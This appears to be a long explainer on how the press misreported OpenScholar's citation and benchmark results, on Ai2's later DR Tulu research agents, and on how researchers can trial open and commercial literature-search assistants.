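The University of Washington correctly explained that the researchers trained the model and then created a set of papers for it "to pull from". NUS WING, a research group at the National University of Singapore, summarized the article in *Science*. Its summary, *Open-source AI for science*, also describes OpenScholar as searching a database.

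The difference affects anyone who wants to run the system. A reader who thinks the papers are inside the model might download OS-8B alone and ask it for references. Without the datastore, it would probably generate many false ones. The reader might also think that adding new papers requires retraining the model, when they only need to be added to the datastore. And a model trained exclusively on open-access papers would be much more open than OS-8B, because outsiders could inspect all of its training data.

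Nature Asia made a smaller error by calling the 45 million papers "up-to-date". The team ran its published tests with an older datastore that ended in January 2023.

### What "hallucination-free" leaves out

The team found no invented papers among OS-8B's citations in computer science or biomedicine. In its launch post, Ai2 said the model stays grounded in real papers "by construction", meaning the system gives it real papers to cite. Times Higher Education turned this into "hallucination-free" in the line under its headline, though in the passage the article quotes, the researchers more cautiously claim a "substantial reduction in citation hallucinations".

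A real paper may still not support the sentence that cites it. On the questions with expert-written answers, fewer than half of OS-8B's citations passed the automatic check for support. Even allowing for how strict that check was, the citations were not free of errors.

Times Higher Education mentioned unsupported citations only for OpenScholar's competitors. It quoted the paper's finding that when other models cited real papers, those papers' abstracts mostly didn't support the claims. A reader would naturally assume that OpenScholar didn't have this problem.

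In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, three newer commercial tools produced unsupported claims and quotation errors even when they had all 102 articles on a topic. Advertising "real citations" therefore doesn't guarantee that the cited papers support the tool's claims.

Times Higher Education gave two different ranges for invented references from the same paper. It attributed 78% to 90% to "ChatGPT-4 or other LLMs such as Llama", then quoted 78% to 98% a few lines later. The abstract gives the first range for GPT-4o alone. The second matches the preprint's results for GPT-4o and two Llama models together, and the 98% comes from a Llama model. Neither range applies to a commercial assistant that can search.

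### Who OpenScholar beat

The team tested GPT-4o without web search, not the ChatGPT product people use, so the headline "Beats ChatGPT" described a comparison that isn't in the paper.

Open Source For You reported that OpenScholar had outperformed Perplexity in citation accuracy. The OpenScholar team scored Perplexity's answers for correctness but did not score its citations.

The University of Washington described GPT-4o as "recent" when it was 21 months old. It also wrote that OpenScholar outperformed every system in the tests, although PaperQA2 had better citation scores than OS-8B on two of the four sets of questions. It gave the number of expert-written long answers as 250 instead of 208, but this error doesn't affect the comparison.

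The claim "outperforms PhDs" needs a similar correction. The human writers were PhD students and postdocs, so the label is fair, but they spent only about an hour on each answer and had no AI tools. Bordoloi compared the system with years of research and "weeks or months of writing", which would describe a dissertation. According to Times Higher Education, the human answers averaged 424 words, so each was a short answer to one question rather than what a doctoral student would call a literature review.

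The OpenScholar answers averaged 706 or 1,447 words, depending on the version. The preprint gave lower averages of 579 and 716 words for the two OpenScholar versions, and 290 for the humans. The article doesn't explain the change. The higher figures slightly strengthen the concern that experts preferred the AI answers partly for their length. Times Higher Education deserves credit for printing the lengths next to the preference results so that readers could consider this themselves.

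### What outsiders thought

*Nature*'s news story had the best account of the commercial comparison. It reported that in the 14 months since the preprint, companies such as OpenAI had used similar methods to add deep research tools, which had "greatly improved their accuracy". Readers could infer that OpenScholar's lead over GPT-4o might not apply to current products. The story also reported, in a passage Price quotes, that OpenScholar doesn't always find the most relevant papers and can't go beyond its database.

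The same story quoted Mushtaq Bilal, a researcher at Silvi, a Copenhagen company with its own AI tool for literature reviews. He said that if researchers could use OpenScholar for free, "it can become one of the most popular apps for scientific searches". Bilal was predicting that the tool would be popular and wasn't vouching for its answers, though praise from a competitor is usually more credible than praise from a partner. His condition was already partly met, since the demo had been free for more than a year.

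Min-Yen Kan, who leads the Singapore group and works on digital libraries and language processing, told *Science* that publishing open research like this was important "because it is replicable". This is largely true of OS-8B but much less so of OS-GPT4o, which produced the most impressive result. According to NUS WING, the *Science* article also included warnings that paywalled papers are missing and that researchers who rely too much on summaries may lose skills and overlook nuance.

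Readers of Times Higher Education were more sceptical. One commented that the tool "simulates the results of learning but bypasses the learning process". Another called it a "super-search engine" and doubted that AI could interpret or conjecture. These are anonymous comments rather than tests, but they raise an objection that preference scores don't address. Students write literature reviews partly to learn the field, and a better summary doesn't help with that. This applies equally to open and commercial tools.

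Quotations can also change between a press release and a news story. In the university's release, Asai said that many scientists were using OpenScholar "and because it's open-source, others are building on this research". Open Source For You moved the full stop, making "because it's open source" the reason scientists were using OpenScholar. Asai's remark about open source referred to developers. Most users accessed OpenScholar through a free website, and the release doesn't show that they cared about the licence.

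The magazine also quoted Asai as saying "it might cite some research papers that weren't the most relevant", without explaining what "it" was. Asai was describing an early experiment with Google's search data, but a reader would probably take the quote as a criticism of OpenScholar.

The price claim changed too. *Nature* reported only that OpenScholar costs "a fraction" of the price of GPT-5 with deep research. AllMind told investors to expect computing costs two to five times lower, without giving a calculation, and suggested betting against shares in Clarivate, which owns Web of Science. The saving on a single answer could be far larger than that, but a small group that rents its own server could pay more to use OpenScholar.

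### Four things to check in the next story

1. **Which version?** Find out which model wrote the answers. For OpenScholar, a 70% preference or a price of 5 cents means that GPT-4o did.
2. **Which baseline?** Check whether the commercial model could search, and how much time and help the human writers had.
3. **What date?** Look up when the tested models came out, because a new paper can describe a comparison that is almost two years old.
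4. **Whose price?** See who calculated it and whether it covers one answer, a subscription or a server that has to stay on all month.

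## Choosing between open and commercial assistants at the end of 2026

OpenScholar is no longer the strongest open assistant, even among those its own developers have released. On 1 December 2026 Ai2 released DR Tulu 2, which has half as many parameters as OS-8B and comes close to OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, on ten tests of online research. Newer commercial models are still far ahead. A researcher who wants the best answer is usually better off with a commercial tool. An open one makes more sense for someone who has to keep the tool unchanged for years or keep their questions private.

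### What Ai2 built after OpenScholar

| System | What it does | What is open | Which model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA | Writes reports from Ai2's paper collection | The code | Closed models such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet |
| Asta's report writer | Offers a descendant of ScholarQA on a website | Nothing to download, since Ai2 hosts it | Ai2 chooses |
| Semantic Scholar snippet search | Finds passages in papers | Access to the service, but not the software | None |
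| AstaBench | Tests assistants on research tasks | The questions and scoring code | None, though Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash marks the long answers |
| DR Tulu (2025) | Searches in several steps, then writes a report | Weights, code and training data | Its own 8-billion-parameter model, made from Alibaba's Qwen3 |
| DR Tulu 2 (2026) | Does the same with many more steps | Weights, code and training environments | Its own 4-billion-parameter model, made from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 |

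ScholarQA kept OpenScholar's fixed order of steps but used closed models to write the answers. In Ai2's tests, ScholarQA with Claude Sonnet scored 87.7 on ScholarQA-CS2, the literature test in AstaBench, about 30 points more than OS-8B. ScholarQA with Claude Sonnet cost about $1.30 per question.

Ai2 went back to an open writing model with DR Tulu. The team first trained the model on 16,000 worked examples in which GPT-5 searched and wrote the answers. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question, a grader scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics for Deep Research*, the grading criteria changed during training to include facts the model had found in its own searches.

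DR Tulu's citations are much better than OS-8B's. On ScholarQA-CS2, it scored 88.6 for citation precision and 73.7 for citation recall. OpenAI Deep Research scored lower, at 77.4 and 43.1, partly because the test penalises citations without a quotation. DR Tulu also has a simpler licence than OS-8B. Ai2's *DR Tulu 8B* model card lists Apache 2.0 and says the model is intended for research and education.

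Users can also change where DR Tulu searches. By default, it can search the web, read pages and search for paragraphs in open-access papers. Ai2, quoted in infoDOCKET's *Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence Releases Ai2 DR Tulu* (2025), says users can swap in their own tools, such as a search of local files, without retraining the model. Users can replace the writing model too. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of vague questions, ran GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's tools. A laboratory could use the same setup to compare an open and a closed model while keeping everything else the same.

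The public DR Tulu demo can't take follow-up questions. People in that study had to submit every rewording as a new, complete question.

### How DR Tulu 2 practised without the live web

Training a research agent on the live web is slow and expensive. A single attempt at a hard question often takes more than 100 searches, according to Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, and a full training run can take about 10 million. Search companies charge for each search and limit how many a customer can make per second. Beyond a certain point, adding graphics cards doesn't speed up training, because the cards are already waiting for search results.

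Chen, Faria and colleagues, in *DR Tulu 2*, solve this with a program called DR-Anything, which builds a private imitation of the web:

1. The developer supplies a collection of documents and as few as 100 starting points, such as names or questions from users.
2. A research agent explores the collection from each starting point, then writes a question and a way to check the answer.
3. The program predicts which searches a model would try on that question and downloads the matching web pages once.
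4. The model practises on those stored pages as often as necessary.

The team built three such environments, for general web search, scientific literature and company finance, and trained the model in them one after another. Search fees were $17.52, compared with $4,548 for the same training on the live web. The average wait for search results fell from 186 to 0.8 seconds per attempt.

Training in simulation seems to work as well as training on the live web. Before training, the model's accuracy on the live web averaged 27.5% across the three areas. Training on the live web raised it to 35.4%, and training in simulation raised it to 38.2%. Chen and colleagues also found that training with a weaker search engine gave better results than training with a stronger one. The model became more persistent, presumably because its first search often failed.

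DR Tulu 2 learned entirely from this practice, without worked examples from GPT-5 or another teacher model. This makes it easier to rebuild than the original DR Tulu, because nobody needs the outputs of a closed model that OpenAI may retire. Goodtech's *DR Tulu 2* reports that the model and DR-Anything are licensed under Apache 2.0. A university could therefore use its own documents to train an agent for a field that the big companies neglect.

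The $17.52 does not measure what a user pays per question. Someone who runs the finished model on the live web still needs a search service. If Ai2's 10 million searches and the roughly $5,000 in fees for the original DR Tulu are for the same kind of run, each search cost about a twentieth of a cent, and 100 searches would cost about 5 cents. DigitalOcean charges one cent per search, so 100 searches would cost $1 there.

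### How it compares with commercial models

Local Model Watch's *DR-Tulu2-4B* (2026), a Japanese page about models that people can run at home, reproduces the results from Ai2's model card.

| Model | Who makes it | Average over ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI, closed | 67.9 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, closed | 52.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Alibaba, open weights | 50.2 |
| DR-Tulu2-4B | Ai2, open | 49.3 |
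| Nemotron 3 Super | Nvidia, open weights | 40.8 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | Alibaba, open weights | 39.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, before Ai2's training | Alibaba, open weights | 30.8 |

DR-Tulu2-4B scores 9.7 points higher than the 30-billion-parameter Tongyi DeepResearch, the best earlier open research agent, and within a point of a general model almost 100 times its size. Local Model Watch estimates that DR-Tulu2-4B needs about 10 GB of memory, so it should fit on a 12 GB gaming graphics card, though long research sessions may need more memory.

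The gap to GPT-6.1 Sol is 18.6 points, about as much as Ai2's training added to the starting model's score. On some tests the gap to commercial models is wider. DR-Tulu2-4B scored 44.6% on BrowseComp, which measures how well models find hard-to-locate facts on the web. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many developers' models, lists scores of 89.0% for Claude Opus 5 at 99 cents per question and 82.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol at 50 cents, both using Perplexity's search. The test conditions differed, but that could hardly explain a gap of around 40 points.

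Cheap commercial models are the bigger threat to DR Tulu 2. In another OpenRouter test, an answer counts only if it contains every item on an expected list and no unsupported extras, which is close to what a literature search requires. The best setup answered 574 of 745 questions completely, or 77%, for $3.32 each. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 73.0% for 10 cents each. A self-hosted agent's searches alone might cost more than that, so cost is no longer a good general reason to prefer an open model. Ai2's chart of accuracy against cost per question includes only open models.

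For literature reviews, the older DR Tulu may still be the better choice. The ten tests used to evaluate DR Tulu 2 do not include ScholarQA-CS2, and most of them score whether the final answer is correct rather than how well citations support it. DR Tulu 2 scored 39.0 on FrontierScience-Research, the test closest to scientific work, well below its overall average. Its model card also advises anyone who deploys it to check that each citation supports the claim. Until someone runs ScholarQA-CS2 on DR Tulu 2, a group that cares most about citations should try both models.

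Open systems from outside Ai2 include the Alibaba and Nvidia models and OpenScientist, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in November 2026.

### What commercial products offer

Independent tests of general tools, such as OpenAI's and Google's deep research, are usually out of date by the time they appear. *DRBench Pro* (November 2026) collects results from several earlier benchmarks. In one of them, DeepResearch Bench II, OpenAI's o3 Deep Research scored 40.0 for recalling the expected information, Google's tool with Gemini 3 Pro scored 39.1 and Perplexity's scored 33.1. OpenAI had already withdrawn o3 Deep Research from its API in July.

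DR-Tulu2-4B scored 41.3 on the same benchmark. That score covers the whole report, while the other three figures cover only information recall, so it doesn't show that DR-Tulu2-4B beat the others.

The most recent independent evidence on literature searching is the Spanish plume study from the summer of 2026. It found that access to a university library mattered more than which company's agent ran the search.

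Aaron Tay, a librarian who writes about AI search tools, strongly prefers academic products such as Elicit. He writes in *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For* that they almost never invent references, because they search their own index and can check every citation against it. One way to do this is to give each passage an ID number. The model writes only the number, and ordinary software replaces it with the reference. If the model makes up a number, the software finds no match and can flag it. But Tay estimated that even in the best tools, only about 80% of citations supported the claim.

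Tay wrote this around the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 and expected OpenAI's tool to improve. The criticism of the general tools may therefore be too harsh now, but a closed, checkable index is still an advantage.

Elicit subscribers, for example, can search 545,000 clinical trials and 138 million papers, three times as many papers as OpenScholar's datastore holds. They can also upload documents for Elicit to read. For systematic reviews, which try to find and assess every relevant study, Elicit automates paper screening and data extraction but only "partially" supports the search and the final report. A feature added in September 2026 looks for new evidence and updates earlier work.

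Elicit also calls itself the most accurate AI product for scientific research and reports that its search beat five others on a biomedical test. In Ai2's 2025 comparison, experts ranked Elicit's answers lower than the automatic marking did, but Elicit has since launched a new research agent, so that result may no longer apply.

With products changing this quickly, a small trial on one's own subject is more informative than any published ranking.

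### A trial with 20 known papers

The trial takes an afternoon and measures recall and citation support. Recall is the share of the important papers that a tool finds. Citation support is the share of the tool's citations that back up the sentences they are attached to.

1. List 20 papers that a good answer should cite, including some that are old, new, obscure or paywalled. It is safer to use personal knowledge than the reference list of a published review, because a web-searching tool could find that review and copy from it.
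2. Divide them into four groups of five and write one question for each group. With OpenScholar's limit of ten passages per draft, a single question could never bring up all 20 papers.
3. Put the same four questions to each tool and count the known papers it cites.
4. Pick 20 of each tool's citations at random, open the papers and check the claims. At three minutes each, two tools take two hours.

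Here is an invented example.

| Measure | Commercial assistant | Self-hosted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Known papers found | 15 of 20 (75%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Found by this tool only | 5 | 1 |
| Citations that support the claim | 16 of 20 (80%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |

There is only weak evidence that the commercial assistant is better at finding papers. Both tools found the same ten papers, so the comparison depends on the other six, which split five to one in the commercial assistant's favor. If the tools were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen 22% of the time. A split of six to none would happen only 3% of the time and would be fairly convincing. The difference in citation support is too small to show which tool is better, because a tool that scores 16 out of 20 could have a true rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

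A group about to spend thousands of dollars should therefore repeat the trial with two more topics, though one topic is enough for a single researcher. In this example, the two tools together found 16 papers, only one more than the commercial assistant alone, so using both would add little.

### Five common cases

| Case | Deciding factor | Suitable tool |
|---|---|---|
| Quick orientation in a field | Finding the landmark papers | An academic commercial tool or Asta |
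| Systematic review | Missing almost nothing | Database searches by a librarian, with Elicit or a similar tool for screening |
| Study that needs a frozen tool | Having the same model and papers years later | OS-8B or DR Tulu with a saved paper collection |
| Confidential question | Where the question and the searches go | An open model with local search only |
| Field mostly behind paywalls | Legal access to full text | An agent with a library login, or a tool that reads uploaded papers |

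Tay argues that these tools are best for getting an initial overview of an unfamiliar field, rather than for writing a review to paste into a paper. The most useful output is a timeline, a list of founding papers or a suggested reading order. At 80% citation support, a report with 50 cited claims would contain ten that its sources don't support. Tay considers this acceptable because the researcher will read the papers anyway.

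Newcomers are the least able to notice a mistake, and they may read less than they intended. They should at least open a paper before citing it. If five of the 20 papers in the trial are landmarks, a tool that finds 12 papers including all five is better for a newcomer than one that finds 14 but misses three landmarks. The newcomer will need to ask a colleague which papers are landmarks.

For systematic reviews, the trial can rule out a tool but can't show that one is good enough. A tool that finds 17 of the 20 papers would miss about 30 in a field with 200 relevant studies. Even one that finds all 20 could have a true recall of 86% and miss 28 of the 200. Tay's recommendation of deep research tools also covers only ordinary narrative reviews. The main search should therefore stay with a librarian and the usual databases.

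The software is better suited to screening. Reviewers can test this by mixing the 20 relevant papers with 80 irrelevant ones and having the tool sort them. If it keeps all 20 and rejects 60 of the others, the reviewers have 40 papers to read instead of 100. If it rejects even two of the relevant ones, a person should read everything. Reviewers should also check the tool's quoted reasons against the papers. If 19 of 20 match, the reasons can serve as notes, but reviewers should still confirm any figure that goes into the analysis.

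The case for an open system is clearest when a study needs its tool to stay unchanged, because OpenAI shuts down models. OpenScholar comes with its collection of 45 million papers. DR Tulu's writing is better, but it normally searches the live web, so a team would have to connect it to a saved collection. OpenScholar's datastore is an obvious choice, although DR Tulu's published scores would not apply to that combination.

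In this case, the team should run the four questions three times. If the tool finds 12, 11 and 12 of the known papers but only nine appear in every run, the team should either fix the passages and the random seed or report only those nine. It should also check the same 20 claims in each run. If 18 have support in the first run and only 14 in the third, the wording is changing enough to affect whether claims are supported.

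To keep a question confidential, a downloaded open model also needs a local search tool. In the study of vague questions, for example, DR Tulu sent its searches to one outside company, fetched web pages through another and looked for papers on Semantic Scholar. The simplest check is to disconnect the computer from the internet and see whether the model still answers.

The trial should use a public question from the same field. If the tool finds 13 known papers online and 10 offline, and 17 of 20 citations are accurate both times, working offline for privacy means finding three fewer papers with no loss of accuracy. A researcher can look for the missing papers by hand, using broader search terms that reveal nothing sensitive. When the material is only mildly sensitive, a university's contract with a commercial provider may protect it well enough, and the provider's tool will probably give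 better answers.

In a field where most papers are behind paywalls, the library's subscriptions matter more than the choice between open and commercial assistants, as the plume study suggests. For a small set of papers, researchers can avoid the search problem by uploading PDFs to Elicit or running OS-8B on them locally, if the library's contracts allow it.

The trial should count open and paywalled papers separately. If eight of the 20 papers are open and 12 are paywalled, a tool might find seven open papers and two paywalled ones without a login. With a login, it might find the same seven open papers and nine paywalled ones, raising total recall from 45% to 80%. If it found only three of the eight open papers, its search would be poor, and a login would not fix that. To assess citation support, the trial should also check whether the tool read the full paper or only its abstract. If 18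 of 20 claims hold up with the login but only 13 without it, the tool is probably guessing at details missing from the abstracts when it lacks the login.
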